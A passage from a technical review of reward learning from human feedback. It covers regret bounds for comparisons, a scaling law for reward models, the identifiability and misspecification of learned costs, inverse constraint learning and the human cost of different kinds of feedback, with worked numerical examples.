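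The proof also needed a new version of the eluder dimension. Other researchers had shown that the usual version must grow with κ for answers of this kind, because it counts every error about a reward difference in full. If the true difference is 10 and a function predicts 9, the squared error is 1, although hardly any answer would reveal it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiply the squared error by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the true difference, which reduces it to about 1/22,000. They also measure the fit to past answers by the probability a function assigns to them, instead of by squared differences in reward.

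With this dimension, d_σ, and leaving out constants and logarithms as before, the regret is at most

√(4 · d_σ · log N · T) + κ · d_σ² · log N

The 4 is 1 divided by the slope at zero. Only the first term grows with T, and it doesn't contain κ. For a weighted sum of d features, the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³. The first term grows at the same rate as the best bound for a program that observes noisy rewards directly, so to leading order, comparisons are as statistically efficient as numerical rewards. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), from the same month, also aims to keep the exponential dependence on the range of rewards out of the leading term.

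### When the leading term takes over

With ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, the second term, κd³, is about 22 million. It remains larger than the first term until there are roughly 1.2 trillion comparisons.

The new bound is still a big improvement. Even a program that learned nothing would lose at most 10 per comparison, so a bound is useful only when it is below 10T. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the older bound κd√T falls below 10T after about 485 million comparisons, and the new one after about 2.2 million. One person could not realistically label that many in either case, but both bounds describe the worst case, and a program may do far better.

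Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested several algorithms, including GINOP, on choosing among 30 options with 2,000 simulated comparisons, using linear, smooth and neural rewards. GINOP had the lowest regret overall. In the test with smooth rewards, the next-best method was the only other one that avoids κ. Choosing among 30 options is much easier than learning to drive.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class (realizability) and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the program can search the whole class exactly, both for the best-fitting function and for the largest disagreement among the functions that fit nearly as well. For weighted sums and kernels, this search takes about as much computing as existing methods. For general classes, including ordinary neural networks, Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient search to future work.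 Chen and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

### Fewer questions than trips

A person doesn't have to judge every trip a simulated car makes, even if it makes millions. Wang and colleagues put a program between the person and an ordinary algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. The program keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the car completes a trip, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better or worse the trip was than one fixed reference trip. If they do, the program supplies the reward itself. Otherwise it asks for repeated comparisons of the two trips and uses the average answer.

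The number of human answers is at most about d²κ²/ε², where d is the eluder dimension and ε is the reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate. This bound doesn't depend on the number of trips driven. If a table's eluder dimension is a thousand times that of a weighted sum, it could need up to a million times as many answers. For one algorithm, Wang and colleagues built the comparisons directly into the learning, which reduced the dependence on the dimension from cubic to linear, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards.

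Repeating a question helps only if the answers are independent. A person who sees the same two trips again would probably give the same answer, so each repeat would have to go to a different person.

Wu and Sun studied how much a program can reduce its regret by asking more questions. Their program randomly samples plausible reward functions and asks about a pair of trips only when these functions differ enough on it. Over T rounds, it can limit its regret to about T^(1−b) with roughly T^(2b) questions, for any b up to 1/2. In a million rounds, asking every time (b = 1/2) gives a regret of about 1,000, while asking only 1,000 times (b = 1/4) gives about 32,000. These figures omit all factors other than T. An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off as T grows, though Wu and Sun acknowledge that the way their bounds depend on the number of features could probably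 be improved.

### Rates for demonstrations

For demonstrations, the clearest recent result covers only cost functions that are weighted sums of features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a form of the maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues had used for taxi routes. The paper measures how much the learned policy's trajectories differ from the demonstrator's, beyond the difference that would remain with the best possible weights. With d features and n demonstrations, this excess shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, while earlier guarantees shrank only with 1/√n. Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many.

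The rate is faster because the function that training minimises is curved like a bowl near its lowest point. A small error in the weights therefore raises the function's value only by an amount roughly proportional to the square of that error. Since the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√n, this increase shrinks as 1/n.

The proof requires enough demonstrations to bring the estimate close to the minimum of the loss, and every combination of weights must have some effect on behaviour. It doesn't require the true reward to be a weighted sum, but if it isn't, more demonstrations won't close the gap between the best weighted sum and the demonstrator. If the true reward is a weighted sum and actions have deterministic outcomes, no method can improve on the rate at which the weights are estimated by more than logarithmic factors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave richer classes of rewards to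 future work.

### A scaling law for pretrained reward models

Companies that train language models rarely start from nothing. They have a model that already writes reasonable answers, and they want to know how much better it will get if they buy more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly with

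√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, a limit on how far training may move the probabilities of the model's answers away from where they started. If K is too small, the model can't make full use of the labels. If it is too large, training starts to exploit errors in the learned reward, and the true reward may fall.

The formula comes from a selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above and the best of 100,000 is 4.4 above. For large n, the best of n draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help a program find anything much better than the best of 2M draws. Similarly, a divergence budget of K allows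 it to pick the best of about e^K draws. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit of this form and constructed a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of it when M and K are large, even if people's judgments are noisy.

To test the law, they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels and served as the true reward. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers with a language model. From N of these answers, they selected the one that the trained reward model scored highest, and they tried many values of N. Increasing N uses more of the divergence budget.

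When the number of comparisons M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6. Its square root, and therefore the predicted leading term, rises by about 40%. Another 40% increase would take roughly 60 billion comparisons.

For the smallest model with error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted very slightly better than the square root of log M for the smallest model with noisy labels. For the larger models with error-free labels, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M, though the differences in R² were small. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fitted curve also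 had a free starting level, so the measured gain didn't have to rise by exactly 40%.

Although 33.6% of the noisy labels differed from the error-free ones, the same curve explained about 95% or more of the variation. This is encouraging, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

Two choices in the experiment affect how a company should read the results. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels, and 600 labels spread over 600 prompts might have done better. Barreto and colleagues' bound similarly favours spreading labels over many raters. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best value of N for each model, and a company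 that has only the learned reward could easily choose a worse one.

### Worst-case losses and average gains

The regret bounds and the scaling law measure different things. Regret is the distance from one fixed best option, and its average can shrink towards zero. In the selection problem, there is no best answer to reach, and more labels keep leading to slightly better ones. With 500 times as many comparisons, a regret bound proportional to √T gives an average regret about 22 times lower, while the gain predicted by the scaling law rises by only 40%.

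The starting points also differ. A regret bound covers a program that starts with only its function class and has to learn the hardest reward in that class. Aouad and colleagues measured the average improvement over a language model that was already competent. Their formula doesn't include a function class, because the upper limit holds however a program learns from the comparisons. We therefore can't use the law to work out whether a weighted sum would need fewer labels than a network to reach a given gain. The experiments don't answer this either, because they compared only pretrained networks of different sizes.

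A program can have a low average loss and still fail on the cases that matter most for safety. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two features in which random sampling fails. On all prompts but one, the two answers differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the second feature decides which answer is better. If the pool contains 100,000 prompts and people judge 1,000 chosen at random, there is at least a 98% chance that the program gives the second feature no weight and picks the wrong answer on the remaining prompt. The loss on that prompt is about 11.5, but the average loss over all prompts is about 0.0001.

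Das and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses the prompt and pair of answers it is most uncertain about. They prove that when the learned function is a weighted sum of known features, the loss on the worst prompt then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the algorithm can choose a rare prompt only if someone has put it in the pool.

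## What feedback cannot settle, and what a wrong class does

A program can collect far more labels than the bounds require and still learn the wrong cost. Sometimes the feedback is ambiguous: several costs in the class fit every answer equally well, and more answers of the same kind can't separate them. Theorists call a cost identifiable if unlimited feedback of a given kind would single it out. At other times the class is misspecified, meaning that no cost in it matches what the person wants.

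### Many costs for one route

Suppose a driver can get to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. Reaching the bridge costs 2 and crossing it costs 3, for a total of 5. Reaching the tunnel costs 4 and driving through it costs 4, for a total of 8. The driver always takes the bridge. A program trained on these trips learns only that the bridge has the lower total, so totals of 0 and 1,000 fit the trips as well as 5 and 8.

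Even if the program learned both totals exactly, it wouldn't know which part of the bridge trip the driver dislikes. If we add 3 to the cost of reaching the bridge and take 3 off the cost of crossing it, the steps cost 5 and 0 and the total is still 5. This kind of change is known as potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

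r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is −3 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The formula adds a state's potential when the car arrives and subtracts it when the car leaves, so the two cancel. The total therefore changes only by an amount that depends on where the trip starts and ends.

Uncertain outcomes allow another kind of change to the costs. Suppose braking on a wet road stops the car 90% of the time and makes it skid 10% of the time. If a stop costs 0 and a skid costs 10, braking costs 1 on average. If a stop and a skid both cost 1, braking also costs 1 on average. A driver who minimises the average cost brakes in the same situations either way.

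### What each kind of feedback leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback the same, however much of it is collected. They call the change in the braking example redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

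| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward that make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by an expert whose choices follow the maximum-entropy model | Potential shaping, redistribution, and any change to steps that nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trips, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any change to steps that nobody can reach |
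| Comparisons of segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, without errors | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes to impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Demonstrations settle neither example, but comparisons of segments can settle both, because a person can compare a skid directly with a stop, or the approach to the bridge with the crossing.

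Comparisons with errors can reveal more than comparisons without them. A person who never errs always picks the better overtake, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. But if a person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and picks the better overtake 73% of the time, the difference is 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and on seeing every pair often enough to know the percentages. Many other patterns of error don't reveal the size of a difference at all.

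### When the ambiguity matters

A car maker who only wants the best policy for the same roads can usually ignore this ambiguity, because the rewards that fit the feedback generally share their optimal policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains an extreme example. Suppose a driver brakes at an amber light 80% of the time, and we set the reward for braking to log 0.8, or −0.22, and the reward for driving on to log 0.2, or −1.61, with rewards for every other situation set the same way. Under the maximum-entropy model, these rewards reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, though they only restate the driver's habits and contain nothing about collisions. The paper proves that they give the same difference in value between any two policies as every other reward that fits, as long as actions keep leading to the same outcomes and γ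 doesn't change.

Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because they only rank the outcomes. Suppose a person prefers trip A to trip B, and B to C, and the car must choose between B and a manoeuvre that leads to A half the time and C the other half. The right choice depends on how much worse C is, which the ranking doesn't show. People would have to compare such gambles directly.

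The ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. If the tyres wear down and the chance of a skid rises to 50%, the average cost of braking is 5 under the first set of costs but still 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the outcome, then wherever an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can give that action any average value in the new environment. Letting the reward depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but shaping still leaves the reward ambiguous when outcomes change.

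Economists usually deal with this by normalising, which means fixing the reward of one action in every state. They often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. This singles out one reward function, but it matches what the driver wants only if doing nothing is worth zero in every state, and we can't tell from the driver's behaviour whether it is.

### Comparing any two trajectories

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied cost functions that are weighted sums of features. They measured ambiguity by the volume of weights that fit all the feedback, and proved that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller volume than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

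A car could overtake in three ways. The first stays in the centre of the lane and keeps a full gap. The second is 2 metres off centre with a gap 1 metre short, and the third is 1 metre off centre with a gap 2 metres short. An expert demonstrates the first, which is best for any positive weights on the two errors, so the demonstration doesn't show which weight is larger. If someone says whether the second or the third is better, that one comparison shows which weight is larger.

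The proof relies on the other kinds of feedback being special cases of comparisons. Demonstrations and corrections compare only trajectories with the same starting point, and an emergency stop compares only carrying on with standing still, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories. To show that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison adds new information. For corrections, this requires at least two starting points, because unlimited corrections can settle as much as unlimited comparisons if every trajectory starts from the same place.

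The theorem also places no limit on the number of questions. A car that makes 20 left-or-right choices has about a million possible routes, which form over 500 billion pairs. With only a few weights to learn, most of those comparisons would be redundant, but somebody still has to find the useful ones. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each demonstration implies many comparisons.

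In another test, where the questions were random and the grids contained lava, the program learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. People tend to stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random routes seldom differ in how much lava they touch. So the advantage of comparisons depends on choosing them well or asking for a very large number of them.

Some ambiguity remains however many questions people answer about one environment. In a flat town, no route is steeper than another, so every weight on steepness fits the feedback, and the car may then behave badly in a hilly town. Larian and colleagues prove this for any pair of environments where the second allows feature differences that the first doesn't. They also wrote a program that picks informative environments, then questions within them. After feedback from an average of 4 to 12 environments, depending on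 the task and the kind of feedback, the rewards it learned led to little or no loss in ten new environments. The program had access to the true reward and every answer was correct, so the result shows what well-chosen feedback can settle but doesn't establish how much people's feedback would settle in practice.

### Inferring what a driver avoids

Safety engineers often want a constraint, meaning a set of forbidden states, instead of a full cost function. Inverse constraint learning infers the constraint from safe demonstrations by assuming that when an expert passes up a high reward, a constraint must forbid taking it.

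The program is given the reward for each task, such as getting from one place to another quickly. It starts with no constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. It then looks for the constraint that penalises this policy most compared with the expert. If the policy drives straight through a tree and the expert goes round it, the new constraint forbids the area around the tree. The program trains a new policy under that constraint and repeats the process.

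The expert may also have had no reason to visit a place. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, ran a related method on a grid of 36 cells with two simulated experts. One liked walking on grass, the other liked rocks, and both had to avoid water. From 20 demonstrations, the program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several safe cells that neither expert had visited.

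The maximum-entropy formula explains this mistake. Its denominator, Z, sums over only the permitted paths. Forbidding an unvisited cell makes Z smaller without removing any demonstration, so the demonstrations can only become more probable. Shah and colleagues stop forbidding cells when the improvement gets small, which limits the number of mistakes but doesn't distinguish dangerous cells from those the demonstrators had no reason to visit.

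### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Even with demonstrations that cover every safe state, the program may not find the obstacle itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal version of the method learns the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable.

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed less than 25 metres from a wall it can't steer around, it hasn't crashed yet, but it will. A safe expert never enters this state. The expert behaves the same whether it is avoiding only the wall or also every state that leads inevitably to it, so we can't tell from demonstrations which it is doing.

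The learned constraint therefore depends on the vehicle. A lorry travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. A constraint learned from safe lorry drivers would forbid the car from going that fast 40 metres from the wall, although the car could easily stop in time.

In the opposite direction, the car's constraint allows a lorry to be 30 metres from the wall at that speed, which is too close for it to stop. This does no harm if the lorry's program plans the whole trip, because it will predict that the lorry would later break the constraint. If the program checks only the current state, the lorry would crash. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from labels of unsafe steps and moved it from one simulated robot to another. Those labels mark the failure itself, which probably helped the cost transfer.

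Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle in wind. They gave one version strong control over its speed and turning and another weak control, and trained on about 200 demonstrations for each. The learned regions resembled the true backward reachable tubes, which they calculated separately. The region was larger for the car with weak control and close to the obstacle itself for the agile car. They suggest that the common use of agile robots in earlier experiments has hidden the difference.

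As a possible remedy, they propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. With the car and the lorry, only the car's 25 metres would remain forbidden, and adding vehicles with better brakes would move the boundary closer to the wall. They haven't tested this yet.

For a single vehicle, the larger set is useful because a safety system has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the learned set to train a filter that overrides a controller only when its next action would be unsafe. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained on true safety labels. However, the method assumes that the expert would follow a known controller if safety weren't an issue. If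 the expert leaves that controller's route for another reason, the method labels the skipped states as dangerous.

### Constraints from safe driving alone

Inverse constraint learning normally requires trying policies that may break the constraint, or using recordings of others breaking it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use imagined violations instead. Their method learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the state, then takes a short piece of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly at random and predicts the result. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including the estimated reward for the steps that follow, the method treats it as forbidden.

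The reasoning is valid if the expert is perfect and the predictions are exact. Such an expert would have earned more if it could have done so without breaking a constraint, which means the altered version must break one at some step. The argument doesn't show which step, and the program raises the average cost of the whole imagined piece. Credit assignment is therefore a problem here, as it is with safe/unsafe labels for segments.

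In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Their method averaged 0.71, while an earlier method averaged 0.43 even though it also had recordings that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one, but it earned less reward on three.

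They also tried a much smaller class, in which they knew the form of the constraint and had to learn only one number, such as the position of a boundary. For one simulated robot, a single demonstration gave an estimate of −2.98, when the boundary's true position was −3. For another robot with the same boundary, the estimate was −2.05. That robot's demonstrations fitted the conditions for an optimal expert less well, and the method can account for a departure from optimal behaviour only by moving the constraint.

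The assumption that the reward is known is a strong one outside a simulator. For example, a driver may avoid a fast road because it is ugly. If the reward counts only travel time, the program will infer that the road is forbidden.

### A precise estimate of the wrong cost

If the true cost function is outside the class, fitting by likelihood with enough data returns the function in the class whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, on average, over the questions people were asked.

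Suppose the only feature is the distance from the lane's centre, with a single weight w. People compare a path in the centre of the lane with a path 1 metre off centre. On an open road the centred path is better by 2, so with β = 1 they pick it 88% of the time. If a stopped van blocks the lane, the centred path is worse by 2 and they pick it 12% of the time. The program has to fit the same w to both cases. If 90% of the questions show an open road, people pick the centred path about 80% of the time overall, and the best fit is w = 1.4. This is too low for the open road and has the wrong sign for the blocked lane.

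The standard error of w falls from about 0.25 after 100 answers to about 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong for both scenes. It also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them showed a van, w would be zero, implying that nobody cares about lane position. In Biyik and colleagues' mini-golf study, optimizing the weighted sum likewise kept producing shots at the edge of the robot's range, and more answers could not have helped.

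Keeping a probability for every cost in the class doesn't solve the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods infer which of the available costs is correct without checking whether any of them is.

### Detecting that no available cost fits

Their remedy is to estimate β along with the weights, a signal that Bobu and others later used to decide when a robot should ask for feature traces. A low β for every set of weights suggests that no cost in the class explains what the person did. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. (Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions the same, so the robot only considers weights with a combined length of 1. Otherwise β would have no fixed meaning.)

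When someone pushes the robot's arm, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the push has a squared size of 12. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 10, β is 1.75. If it has a squared size of 2, most of the effort had no purpose that the robot knows of, and β is 0.35. The robot then barely changes its weights.

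Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's cost function had features for efficient movement, height above the table and distance to a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. When they kept it away from their bodies, a distance that no feature measured, β was low for every set of weights.

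The method failed when the person started in a different position, while the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some people's paths around their bodies also went around the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed when a known one happens to vary with it. To detect the mistake, the robot needs demonstrations in which one changes without the other.

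A low β can also be a false alarm. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The formula's best path moves the cup down to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked poor. The 12 demonstrations together led to the right weights. With corrections from 12 other people, β was significantly higher on average when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting, but individual values varied widely. A robot that raised an alarm at every low value would often interrupt people who were only a little clumsy.

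### Trading one failure for the other

A larger class can fix misspecification, but only with feedback about the cases the smaller class got wrong. In the van example, the engineer could add a second weight that applies only when there is a van. The class then contains the true cost, and the program finds it with enough answers about both scenes. But if no question shows a van, every value of the new weight fits the answers equally well. The smaller class gave a wrong answer about vans, while the larger one leaves the answer to depend on something other than the feedback, such as a penalty on large weights or the network's pretraining.

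For safety, having no answer is often better than having a wrong one, as long as the program can detect that it has none. A program that keeps every cost function that fits the feedback can detect that they disagree about vans, then ask a question or avoid the situation. This is much harder with a neural network, because training normally returns only one of the many cost functions that fit. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks and looked for disagreement among them, but three is a tiny sample of the cost functions that would fit the same answers.

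A larger class also makes misspecification harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive class is more likely to contain some cost that explains a given correction reasonably well, even if that cost is wrong. The robot may then need much more feedback before no single cost in the class can explain all of it. The amber-light rewards are the limiting case. If the reward can be any function of state and action, some reward fits any behaviour perfectly under the maximum-entropy model, provided the person takes each available action at least some of the time. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model of the person is right.

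A larger class is not always the safer choice, even though it is less likely to leave out the true cost. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared three versions of a weighted sum. The simplest has a weight for each feature. The most expressive also learns the value the teacher wants each feature to have, such as a preferred distance from an object. The third puts weights on a fixed list of possible values. With simulated teachers, a learner typically did best when its version matched the teacher's.

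An engineer can't apply this result directly, because nobody knows in advance which structure a real person's preferences have. The result does suggest starting with a small class and enlarging it when it no longer fits the feedback. Each addition then needs its own feedback. If the engineer adds a weight for vans, people have to judge scenes with vans in them. Similarly, a robot that has just learned about bodies needs demonstrations in which the body and the laptop are on different sides.

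## What each kind of feedback costs people

Most studies measure feedback by counting queries to a simulated teacher, a program that answers in place of a person. Halving the number of queries may save a real person much less than half the work, or none if each query takes twice as long to answer.

### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher

The broadest comparison of feedback kinds also relies on a simulated teacher. Metz and colleagues trained a neural network on about 10,000 labels of one kind, then used the reward the network learned to train a simulated agent. They did this with the same type of network for each of six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six robots that walk, run or swim, one robot arm and three driving scenarios.

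| Kind | What one label contains |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for the total reward of a segment of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert program, which counts as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | The expert's attempt from the same starting point as a worse segment |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar steps |
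| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such clusters |

With error-free labels, the two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice. In three environments, some kinds produced agents as good as the expert. For the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

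The researchers then added random errors of a comparable size to each kind of feedback. Descriptions held up best, while ratings and comparisons caused a larger drop in the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. This correlation is a poor predictor of how well an agent performs. Some agents with a humanoid body came close to the expert although their learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one. Moderate noise even improved some agents, especially those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect the noise helped because the errors mostly affect near-ties, so the network learns more from clear differences.

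Combining kinds of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models matched the best single kind for one running robot, but for a walking robot it did no better than the average single kind. In a preliminary test with simpler rewards, pairs without corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that test, and adding them tended to lower the score.

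Descriptions may have done so well because the simulated teacher gave very precise ones. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, so a cluster averages about 50 similar steps, and the teacher reports their exact average reward, which a person would find very hard to do. Each description also applies to one typical situation, whereas a rating covers 50 successive steps and the network has to infer which of them earned the reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice.

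When the researchers reduced the number of labels, comparisons still worked relatively well, while ratings and descriptions worked noticeably worse. This is encouraging for comparisons, since few people will give 10,000 answers. But the researchers deleted labels at random, whereas a person asked for only a few descriptions could describe larger clusters, which might work better.

### What a simulated teacher can show

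Metz and colleagues defend simulation because it allows larger experiments that others can repeat. Ten environments, six kinds of feedback, and five sets of 10,000 labels for each combination come to 3 million labels. People would need 2,500 to 4,200 hours to give that many, even at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured for comparing short clips. A simulated teacher can also repeat its answers with different amounts of noise. And because the true reward is known, researchers can measure how far the learned reward is from it, which they can't do with a person's private preferences.

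This defence is strong when researchers compare two methods that use the same kind of label, but much weaker when they compare different kinds, because they decide how accurate the teacher is at each. People may be good at comparisons and bad at demonstrations, or the reverse. Metz and colleagues note that the noise they used may underestimate human error, because people also misclick and misunderstand the task. They also count a demonstration and a click as one label each when they set equal budgets.

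### A slider instead of a choice

A more informative answer could reduce the number of questions. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people show how much they prefer one trajectory by moving a slider between −1 and 1. They model its position as

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α · δ)

Here r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two trajectories, δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and α is the fraction of δ that is enough for a person to have a strong preference. Values below −1 or above 1 put the slider at the nearest end. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, a reward difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.4.

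When the reward is a weighted sum, a choice between two options narrows the possible weights to a half-space. If α and δ are known, an exact slider answer between the two ends narrows them to a single plane. The slider had 21 positions, so an answer could carry up to 4.4 bits of information, compared with up to 1.6 bits for a choice between A, B and "about equal".

People place a slider less accurately than the main simulations assumed. Those simulations used errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but after pilot trials with people, Wilde and colleagues raised it to 0.35. With errors of that size, someone who means 0.3 puts the slider on the wrong side of the middle about 16% of the time. They acknowledge that their model of slider answers may be part of the reason the 0.35 is so high.

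Two studies, with 18 and 14 people, compared a slider with choices as ways to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method. The program predicted people's later answers better after learning from the slider than from choices (p < 0.001), but those later answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. People also rated the trajectory the robot calculated to be best after each method. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the slider and choices, and people found choices slightly easier to give (p < 0.01).

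The slider improved predictions but did not detectably improve the robot's behaviour. Whether it saves people time also depends on how long each answer takes. If a slider answer takes ten seconds and a choice takes five, the fair comparison is ten slider answers against twenty choices.

### Estimating how reliable people are

People are better at some kinds of feedback than others, but many methods set β, the reliability term in the formula for reward-rational choice, to the same value for every kind. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They tell the person which reward to aim for, collect some feedback and find the β that makes this feedback most probable.

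If β is set too high, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. Suppose someone mistakenly picks a route whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. With β = 1, this answer has a probability of 27% under the true reward, which therefore remains plausible. With β = 10, the probability is 0.0045%. Setting β too low is safer. If the person never errs, the true reward still fits the answers at least as well as any other, though the program's estimate is less certain.

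The most informative kind of feedback also depends on β. In simulation, demonstrations carried the most information when people were very reliable, because each one is a choice among all possible trajectories. When people were unreliable, comparisons carried more, because the program can choose two trajectories whose comparison is informative, whereas an unreliable demonstrator often produces a trajectory that reveals little about the reward.

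Estimating β helped when simulated people were short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moment of a trajectory. It made no difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen, because a single reliability level couldn't describe their choices well.

The researchers then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so demonstrating was hard. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

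Estimating β requires extra feedback. For each kind, the program used 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and then five more to learn the reward. The extra feedback may be worthwhile if the same estimate works for many later tasks. Ghosal and colleagues don't model the time and mental effort each query takes, so their program may request a demonstration that is only slightly more informative than a comparison, even when the comparison would take a fraction of the time.

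### Ratings and progress labels

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how long people took to give two kinds of feedback. They recruited two groups of 20 people online. One group rated a robot's behaviour 30 times from 0 to 100, and the other estimated 30 times, on the same scale, how much of the task was complete. The ratings took an average of 23 minutes 10 seconds per person, or 46 seconds each, and the progress estimates took 22 minutes 3 seconds, or 44 seconds each.

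The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.442), and neither were the differences on a standard questionnaire about workload. Yu and colleagues conclude that progress labels take no extra time or effort. With 20 people per group, the evidence for this conclusion is rather weak. By their Bayesian analysis, the measured times are only about twice as probable if the groups don't differ as if they do.

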